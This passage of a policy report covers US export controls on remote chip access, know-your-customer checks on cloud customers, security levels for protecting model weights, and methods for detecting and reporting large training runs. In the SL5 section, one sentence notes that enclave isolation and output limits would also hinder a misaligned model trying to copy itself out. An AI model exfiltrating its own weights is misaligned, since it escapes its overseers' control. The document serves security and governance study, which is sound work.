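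Federal rules instead address customer checks through export controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms on which the agency agreed that January to consider sales of certain chips to China, including conditions on remote users. The seller has to describe the buyer's customer checks to BIS and list every intended remote user located in, or with a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The buyer therefore does the checking and the seller vouches for it. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the accuracy of relevant claims by any method it sees fit, but in practice American officials can't inspect a Chinese data center without Beijing's cooperation.

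These terms bind only companies that want a licence. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by letting the government control remote use of chips much as it controls their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Senate appears not to have voted on it, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate.

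### The remote-access control of November 2026

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so when it wrote a new control, 15 CFR 744.24, without waiting for Congress, it regulated the chips rather than the rental. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which for this purpose includes China and Hong Kong. It applies even if those companies get the computing power through a middleman. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

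A data center that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, even if its operator had no part in the original sale. The export rules treat a change in how someone uses controlled goods inside a foreign country as a transfer of those goods, so taking on a new kind of tenant counts as a new transfer of the chips. This reasoning seems to leave a gap within the United States, because a data center in Virginia that rents to a Chinese company exports nothing. Only something like the Remote Access Security Act would cover that rental.

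In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company ignores what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out more. Without that definition, an operator could protect itself by asking no questions. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

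The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

so 758 H100s are enough to cross the line. For AMD's MI325X, which BIS puts just under 21,000 TPP, the number is about 570. Nvidia's B300, launched in 2025, manages around 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 60,000, so roughly 200 of them reach the threshold. Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, and three racks are over the limit.

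This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. Meta's Prometheus site has about a thousand times as much computing power. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, a typical rate in training, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS evidently wants to cover far more than the training of leading models, and its notice also mentions running models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether an operator must combine all its customers' use or count each customer separately. The law firm refers to computing power provided to "companies", while BIS's summary refers to "an entity". If use is combined, ten unrelated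 Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would put an operator over the limit, but if customers are counted separately, each could rent 750 without a licence. Operators will presumably ask BIS to clarify this before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these less of a threat. The exemption is reasonable in principle, but it depends on how customers use the chips, which is the hardest thing for a provider to verify. A Chinese retailer can rent a thousand chips for product recommendations and use them at night to train a language model, and the provider's bill may look much the same.

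Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which are a serious threat only to operators that still want more chips.

### Shell companies, resellers and split orders

The best-documented test of know-your-customer checks is the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company. Nvidia, as the chip seller, had to check Megaspeed, but cloud operators face the same questions about their customers.

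Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025), and soon became a very large customer. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) puts its purchases of Nvidia chips at more than $4.8 billion over two years. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the investigation in a joint statement with Commerce in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

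A check of Megaspeed's ownership would have led to a Singaporean businessman. When Cheong and Lim (2025) looked for him in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, they found that his investment company's address was a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company. Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed's then chief executive as one of the people who controlled Megaspeed. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role. Her case shows why the banking definition of a beneficial owner includes control as well as shares. It also shows why the control part is so hard to apply, since shares are listed in a register but police had to investigate to form a view about control.

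Screening against lists would not have helped. Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List in mid-November 2026, more than two years after American officials became suspicious, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Nvidia's own blacklist may also have failed. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*, attributes the $4.8 billion of purchases to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian affiliate, and dates them from June 2024 to February 2026. If those dates are right, the affiliate kept receiving equipment for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Mills is a weak source for a claim this serious, but the risk exists wherever a seller screens individual company names instead of the whole corporate group.

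Shipment monitoring and physical inspection, both older methods, did better. Commerce first noticed the company while monitoring shipments, and according to Mills, inspectors found Nvidia equipment still sealed at its Malaysian data center. Construction delays or something else innocent could explain the sealed boxes, but they also raise the suspicion that the chips are going somewhere else, which paperwork alone would not have done.

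Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a law firm to count its chips. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no charges as of December 1. It also records that Singapore complained of receiving "limited information or assistance" after asking Washington for help in September 2025. The affair shows that a company could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips while outsiders remained unsure who was in charge of it, though it doesn't prove that Megaspeed broke the law.

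Resellers create the same problem further down the chain, because the provider sees only the middleman. The Johor company might rent chips to a firm in Dubai that rents them to another in Hong Kong. The November rule covers indirect access, but the operator has to rely on what the firm in Dubai tells it. The cloud operator in the middle of a chain is sometimes itself under suspicion. Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) describes a separate Singapore case over AI servers in which the accused include officers of a group that had its own cloud company.

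Customers can avoid the threshold by splitting their orders. A Chinese company that wants 5,000 H100s could rent about 715 from each of seven unconnected operators and stay below 12,000,000 TPP at each one. It would struggle to train one large model on machines scattered like this, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at each site. Operators may also split their computing power. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Some operators will do this for ordinary business reasons, but others will do it to stay under the limit.

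To address this, Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about their customers. Competitors worry that doing so could breach antitrust law, so Egan and Heim suggest official guidance and private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would catch a customer that used the same name at seven providers, but not one that used seven shell companies, unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

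### Privacy and cost

Cloud companies sell privacy, and their customers include AI developers with valuable code and data. One objection to customer checks is that they would make providers informants for the state and drive business to countries with looser checks. Egan and Heim reply that a provider can do the checks with billing records and identity documents, without looking at anyone's code or data. This works well for checking identity but less well for checking purpose, because billing records can't show whether a customer is training a model or running a product recommendation system. Any regulator serious about checking purpose will want more information. To limit the loss of business, Egan and Heim would have allied countries adopt the same rules, but there is little sign of that so far.

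Customer checks could also lead to profiling. Egan and Heim's warning signs include directors with current posts at research institutions in a country of concern. Many AI researchers have ties to Chinese universities, and a provider that fears a penalty may find it simplest to refuse them all. Banks have similarly closed the accounts of charities and small firms rather than assess their risk. A rule can limit this by penalizing providers for missing paperwork rather than for every bad customer they fail to catch, but it would also reward providers for complete paperwork even when their checks are poor.

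Egan and Heim argue that know-your-customer checks would cost cloud providers less than they cost banks, because the checks would affect only a few customers of a few rich providers. They assumed a threshold near the size of GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. The November threshold is far lower, and many small operators own three racks of B300s. Microsoft can easily pay for a team of investigators, but a start-up in Bangkok with one hall of servers will probably rely on a screening subscription.

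### What a status could add

A government can't offer trusted status as a reward for checks that are already compulsory, but it can use the status to widen them. The November rule requires an operator to find out only whether a customer is from China or another embargoed country, so a secretive developer in Ohio or Geneva with an alarming project raises no issue under 744.24. As a condition of the status, operators could keep the same records on every large customer, regardless of country, and ask what it intends to train. This would revive the idea behind California's clause without a statute covering every cluster.

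Inspection is the other obvious addition, and the Megaspeed case suggests it may matter more than better forms. The 2024 data center status gave officials the right to examine an operator's records on site, including customer files. Such visits raise *p*, whereas operators under the ordinary rule mostly check themselves until something goes wrong.

Faster chips would be little reward for American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries, which already receive them without a licence. Legal certainty might tempt them more. An honest operator fooled by a convincing shell company can't be sure that officials won't later decide it should have known. BIS could agree to presume that an approved operator lacked "knowledge" if it had followed the agreed procedure, checked the whole corporate group and passed its last inspection. The presumption would have to end as soon as the operator ignored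 a warning sign. The government should not repeat the 2024 proposal's offer to let trusted providers stop identifying their customers, because that exemption would appeal most to companies that planned to serve customers they shouldn't.

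## Protecting model weights in the data center

Customer checks can stop the wrong people from renting chips to train a model, but someone who steals a finished model's weights doesn't need to train one. The thief also avoids any report or permission that the training run would have required.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, explains why thieves would target a model's weights over other assets. The weights result from all the computing power, data and research that went into the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of that kind cost less than a cent per thousand words. A thief with the weights can also use the model without the developer monitoring it, and the developer can't take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

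Even if the weights are secure, rivals can still steal a model's capabilities and the research methods behind it. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, without access to the weights. Research methods are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

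### Who guards what

When a developer rents a data center, the provider secures the building, the hardware and the network, while the developer is responsible for its own accounts, code and staff, and for any copies of the weights it keeps elsewhere.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and defending against most of them falls mainly to either the compute provider or the model developer. Only the provider can do much about a break-in at the data center or a tampered server. The developer is better placed to stop an attacker who has tricked an engineer into revealing a password or found a bug in the developer's training software. Bribery is a problem for both, because an attacker can bribe the provider's technicians as easily as the developer's researchers.

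Strong security at the data center doesn't make up for weak security at the developer. In a May 2025 talk titled *Security*, the speaker said that some developers still had weights on researchers' laptops. A thief who can get one of those laptops doesn't need to attack the data center.

The provider also has to protect its customers from one another and from itself. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a "trust dilemma" between the people who use a model, the company that owns it and the operator of the data center. If the operator doesn't clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Servers also contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reconfigure them remotely, whatever software the customer is running. An attacker who takes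 over that computer has a way into the server that bypasses most of the customer's defenses.

Confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a chip is working on it, could let a developer keep its weights secret from the operator. But it isn't yet good enough to replace trust in the operator, whose staff have physical access to the hardware. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips some of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

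An operator's certificate can therefore cover the site and its staff, the machines and their firmware, the separation of customers, and the speed of outbound network connections. It can't cover the developer's engineers, passwords or spare copies of the weights unless the developer runs the data center itself.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. After interviewing about thirty experts, it listed security measures for each level. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

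| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Encrypted weights and a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Machines reserved for the weights, no direct copying by staff, two independent layers of defense |
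| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. The experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed widely on the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and RAND says its lists are not a complete standard.

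In 2024 RAND wrote that Security Level 5 (SL5) was "currently not possible". Nevo, the lead author of that report, later proposed a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard of March 2026 assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The standard puts the weights in "enclaves" with no connection to outside networks, and physically limits how fast data can leave them. Both would also hinder a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out, although the draft has no measures specifically for that.

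The design would be awkward for frontier training. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and anything too big for the slow link has to travel on encrypted disks. Companies increasingly train across several sites connected by fast cables, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that multi-site training may be infeasible under their rules. Running a trained model is easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 data centers that only run trained models can be built today with proven technology. A government could therefore demand much stronger security from a data center that only runs models than from one that trains them.

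Leading companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale. The laptops mentioned in the 2025 talk would have put their owners below SL2. Anthropic announced that same month that it had adopted protections aimed at most non-state attackers, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. It did not claim it could stop a determined state. Data centers have no public ratings of this kind either.

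### What Supplement No. 10 required

The AI Diffusion Rule's conditions for trusted status included the most detailed attempt so far to make operators responsible for weights. The conditions appear in Supplement No. 10, BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, and stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

Paragraph 8 restricted where an approved operator could store the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. The operator could store them in the allied group of countries. Elsewhere, it could use only sites that were owned or run by companies from that group and met the supplement's security requirements. It could not store them in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. These rules did not stop a developer from publishing its weights.

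In paragraph 14, BIS required the data center to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal cloud program, plus nine controls from the NIST catalog on which FedRAMP draws. The added controls included round-the-clock guards and tests in which hired intruders try to get into the building. Operators also had to classify advanced weights as highly sensitive, detect tampering with hardware, have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and keep the server core free of windows.

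Every year a third-party assessment organization (3PAO), a firm accredited to assess clouds for FedRAMP, had to attest that the data center met the NIST controls. The firm had to have already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High, so no one could start a new firm just to approve data centers.

Paragraph 15 dealt with threats specific to AI. Operators had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, which is also one of RAND's SL3 measures. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the rate at which it needed to send data out to function, and enforce that rate as a limit.

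### The six-month rule

The supplement set stricter requirements for an interface if its permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less. Such an interface had to be a "narrow, well-defined API", one that accepted only a short list of requests, such as a question for the model. The operator also had to check it thoroughly for ways to extract the model.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. Six months is about 182.5 days of 86,400 seconds each, so the rate at which the stricter treatment begins is

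$$\frac{10^{12}}{182.5 \times 86{,}400} \approx 63{,}000 \text{ bytes per second}$$

or 63 kilobytes a second. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could carry the whole file out in a little over two hours. Below 63 kilobytes a second, an engineer could have a flexible connection for research or debugging. Above it, the operator could allow only the narrow kind.

A chatbot can cross the threshold with roughly 160 simultaneous users. If it writes 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user, at about four bytes a token, it produces 63 kilobytes a second. In practice, the rule meant that any popular service had to run through a narrow interface. This is sensible because a thief who can only query the model will find it much harder to get the weights than one who can run arbitrary code beside them.

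However, the limit was looser than it looks. RAND warns that a thief might copy only 4 bits of each weight and still have a good model. If the terabyte holds 16-bit weights, the thief would need to copy only 250 gigabytes, which would take about six and a half weeks at 63 kilobytes a second. RAND recommends assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. The supplement didn't specify which size to use.

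It also set the limit for each interface separately. Ten interfaces running at 60 kilobytes a second would each avoid the stricter treatment, but together they could leak the terabyte in less than three weeks. RAND's SL4 measures limit the total data leaving a protected system through all connections to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For one terabyte, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, a fortieth of the rate at which BIS's stricter treatment began.

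RAND's limit allows only about 400 tokens a second from each protected system, which a few users could consume. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. RAND's experts argued heatedly over rate limits. Some thought they could be very effective without much harm to legitimate use, and others thought they would be both useless and crippling. BIS chose a compromise that developers could probably have tolerated, but it relied on the narrow interfaces being as secure as their designers believed.

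A more basic problem with paragraph 15 was that it made the operator responsible for every interface, even though the developer writes most of them in a rented data center. The operator can install a slower cable without seeing the developer's code, but it can't review the developer's software for weaknesses unless the developer hands it over. A developer has good reason not to show its code to a company that may also be a competitor.

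### Whether FedRAMP High is enough

The US government designed FedRAMP for its own unclassified data. The High level covers data whose loss could do severe harm, such as police or emergency records, but it has no special rules for a single file, such as a model's weights, that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and is useful to anyone who copies it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that monitoring tools built for office networks may not handle the volume of data inside an AI cluster. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious machine because idle computing power is expensive. The paper also notes that outside classified settings, standards rarely require enough protection against spies who pick up the signals that electronic equipment gives off.

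FedRAMP High is one item on the SL4 list in RAND's framework, which also calls for a security team of about 100 people and hardware limits on outgoing data. RAND also suspects that an ordinary cloud service can't isolate weights as well as SL4 requires, although a more specialized one might. A data center with only FedRAMP High would therefore fall well short of what RAND thinks is necessary against state hackers.

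Such attackers have breached large cloud companies. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs BIS. A government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

The case for FedRAMP High is mostly practical. When BIS wrote its rule, no auditor could have certified a data center to SL4, because RAND had published a list of measures but no test for them. Under a better standard that nobody can audit, each operator would have to assess itself. FedRAMP already had written requirements and accredited assessors, and the biggest cloud companies already held High approvals for some of their services. Operators can start work on a known baseline immediately, and a government can refuse the status to any operator that fails to meet it.

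Specialists in AI security have largely accepted this argument. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding to it until an AI standard exists. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as additions to the same NIST catalog that FedRAMP uses, but they have not yet mapped FedRAMP High onto their requirements. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in stages, which governments could then use in export and procurement rules.

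BIS's combination of FedRAMP High and AI-specific additions therefore looks about right for its time. The auditing was weaker. The yearly attestation covered the NIST controls in paragraph 14 but, as worded, not the dedicated devices and output limits in paragraph 15. An outside firm would have checked only the general measures, leaving the ones written for model weights to the operator's own monitoring and any inspections BIS chose to make.

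Weight theft is unusually hard to notice because the original file is still there, so an operator with poor security may have no incident to explain. In the compliance formula, *p* will be close to zero if officials wait for a theft to come to light, so they have to test the defenses instead. RAND's SL4 list includes a direct test, in which a team starts inside the protected system and tries to get data out. An assessor could do the same with a worthless file the size of a model, and officials would learn more from the result than from a completed checklist.

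Better standards may arrive soon. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that there were still no established standards specifically for AI data center security. Their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to other work. The agenda for a workshop that month listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a data center framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026). An auditable SL3 standard would be the most useful of these for trusted-operator status, because it addresses threats from criminals and insiders and requires far less rebuilding than the higher levels.

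### What the law asks of developers

Lawmakers have so far put the duty to protect weights on developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer states which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include non-state outside attackers as well as insiders. This requirement is close to RAND's definition of SL3. The code exempts a model if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

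California's SB 53 is less demanding. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but it sets no minimum standard. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day goes further by requiring developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of weights, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit.

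A developer that rents machines from a provider needs the provider's help to meet these duties. OpenAI or Anthropic can write security terms into a contract worth billions of dollars, but a start-up renting a thousand chips will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. An auditor hired by the developer may have no right to enter the provider's building or examine its servers. Even a large customer can't easily find out how well the provider screens its technicians or who is using nearby machines.

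U.S. regulators don't fill this gap. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government hasn't designated data centers as critical infrastructure and that no federal agency is responsible for coordinating their protection. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data center companies to manage cybersecurity risks, but its rules are general and don't mention model weights.

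A security duty on operators would let one inspection of a site cover every developer renting space there, including those too small to negotiate security terms. It would matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on other companies' guards, technicians and locks. It would add much less at Google, which owns its data centers and so is already responsible for both the developer's and the operator's share of security.

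## Reporting dangerous training runs

Unlike guarding a building, reporting a dangerous training run requires an operator to know something about what its customers are doing, and most of what it knows concerns the size of the run. Whether a run is dangerous depends on other facts, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, what data it was trained on and how well its developer can control it. In practice, an operator can report runs that are large or unusual, but someone else has to determine whether they are dangerous.

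### What the operator can see

Heim and colleagues sorted the information available to operators by how far they have to look into the customer's work. Billing records show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. These figures are hard for a customer to falsify, even if it gives a false name. Operators also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep a cluster healthy, and some collect readings from individual chips. They don't normally look at the customer's code and data, and most promise not to.

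The first few kinds of information are enough to estimate how many operations a customer has used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The European Commission (2025) gives a formula in its guidelines for AI developers:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

The number of operations is *C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*, where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time in seconds, *H* is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and *U* is the share of that maximum it actually achieves. The operator knows *N*, *L* and *H* from the contract. It has to measure or guess *U*, but it can find an upper limit for *C* by setting *U* to 1. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 50 days. Even if every chip ran at its top 8-bit speed without pausing, the total would be about 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The operator can therefore tell from the contract alone that this customer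 did not reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

A provider can't tell from a customer's bill whether the customer reached the threshold for reporting a training run. A customer with enough chips to reach it may have trained several small models instead, or run a finished model for the public.

The developer can estimate the total another way. Training a large language model of the standard dense design takes roughly six operations per parameter (weight) for each token in the training data, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The operator doesn't know the parameter or token count, so a regulator that receives estimates from both the operator and the developer can check one against the other.

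### Telling training from other work

In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to be fairly easy to recognize because tens of thousands of chips would work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. The software they reviewed could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but researchers had tested it mostly on jobs they ran themselves. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high when each mistake could lead a regulator to investigate an innocent customer.

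The methods have since improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 test runs, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, and no test used more than eight chips at once.

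Even a 3% false-alarm rate can make most alerts wrong when training is rare. If an operator checks 1,000 jobs and ten of them are training, the software will probably catch all ten. It will also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three alerts in four will be wrong. An operator should therefore use its billing records to rule out small jobs first, and ask the customer about an alert before reporting it to the government.

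Chip readings help an operator watch a customer, but they are less useful to a regulator watching the operator, which controls the machines and could alter the readings. Sensors outside the computers avoid this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to a chip and distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. However, a regulator could hardly attach a probe to every chip in a large data center.

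Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training with one power meter for a whole facility. Training alternates between heavy computation and pauses while the chips share results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five-minute readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, so they also combined readings over a day, which reduced it to roughly 0.1% a day. A day of readings detected 87% of runs even with the best disguise they found, and in a small training test that disguise nearly doubled the computing power needed for the same result.

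These figures are encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real facility of this kind. The meter also detects training only indirectly, by its rhythm, and a company that runs a finished model over a large batch of documents may lawfully produce a similar rhythm. An alarm should therefore lead to questions rather than a penalty.

### Checking a declared run

A regulator may want to know more than a run's size, such as whether the developer used biological data or carried out a safety test. Heim and colleagues concluded that operators could not yet verify such details without seeing code or data. They hoped that confidential computing would let a customer prove one fact about a run while keeping the rest secret, but noted that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

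Another method is to repeat small parts of the run. Developers save snapshots of a model during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how an inspector could pick two neighboring snapshots at random, redo the training between them and see whether the result matches. The inspector doesn't need to repeat much. If a developer has falsified 5% of the record, 60 random samples will include at least one false segment about 95% of the time, because

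$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

For a run with 10,000 segments, that means redoing only 0.6% of the computation. But the inspector runs the developer's own program, which could insert the expected weights instead of learning them, so someone also has to examine the code.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data center that both sides trust and that releases only the answers to agreed questions. It acknowledges that access to code is a major drawback, since code is among the most sensitive information in AI development. Both works deal with agreements between governments, and their methods seem too intrusive for routine checks on cloud customers, though they might suit a dispute over one very large run. The methods also depend on the developer declaring the run, so they complement an operator's usage records but can't replace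 them.

### How long a reportable run takes

Since operators can measure size best, most proposals start with a compute threshold. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would therefore reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

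or about 29 days. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in about three. If the developer used 8-bit numbers and still achieved 40% of the chips' maximum, both times would halve. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

If operators had to report only after a customer's total passed the threshold, the report would therefore come late, perhaps when the run was almost over. The operator knows much earlier that a large run is possible, because the customer has to reserve the chips. The EU relies on the same fact when it requires developers to give notice. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the legislators' explanation that training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". An operator could file a first report when it signs the contract and correct the figure when the run ends.

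### What a threshold misses

Some models may be dangerous even when trained with much less computing power. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A hundred H100s could do that in 29 days, and many customers rent clusters of that size. The operator can't tell which of them are training on biological sequences, so it would have to report them all or take their word for it. More efficient training methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so more capable models will gradually fall below any fixed threshold.

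Reinforcement learning can also be hard for an operator to distinguish from serving a model to the public. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, as they would when answering users. The developer may also have done the earlier training at another company's data center, or started from a model it downloaded. The EU rules count computing power cumulatively, including what went into weights that the developer built on, but an operator sees only the computing done on its own chips.

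Distillation can pass on a larger model's abilities using far less computing power than that model needed. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the computing power used to generate any training data it keeps private, including examples it later discards, but not the power used to train the larger model originally. This is a reasonable compromise, since counting that original training would give nearly every distilled model an enormous total, but a small model with worrying abilities could still fall below the threshold.

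A developer can also spread one run over several operators. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that newer methods, which need less communication between sites, make this much more feasible, and that operators will struggle to detect it unless they share information. Heim and colleagues thought that a well-chosen threshold would discourage this. To keep every part of a 10<sup>27</sup> run below 10<sup>26</sup>, a developer would need more than ten operators, and few companies have that much capacity to rent. Their argument is convincing for the largest runs, but a run of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> needs only two operators.

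*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The objection is weaker as a description of training today, but the paper suggests that large runs could become hard to detect within a decade if training continues to spread out.

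Thresholds are easy to apply and affect very few customers. An operator can identify most exempt customers using records it already has, and customers know in advance whether a rule will affect them. New abilities and their risks are also likely to appear first in models trained with a lot of computing power. Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess the threshold periodically with industry, since any fixed number will soon be out of date.

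The EU treats its own threshold as a first filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations can argue that it is not among the most capable, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is. The weakness of this approach is that the threshold must be kept up to date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 2023 figure and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Officials waste time on too many models if the threshold is too low, but raising it too far will miss capable smaller models.

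### Reporting duties so far

Executive Order 14110 required American developers to tell the government about planned and current training runs, how they protected their weights and how their models performed in safety tests. Companies that owned very large clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting this information through a quarterly survey, which would have covered any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump later revoked the order, and BIS never completed the rule.

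| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Developers and cluster owners | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> with mainly biological data; clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | Continuing reports | $10,000 and a year in prison, for willful breaches |
| BIS proposal (2024, dropped) | Developers and cluster owners | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> a second | Quarterly | Same as above |
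| EU AI Act | Developers selling or offering models in the EU | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
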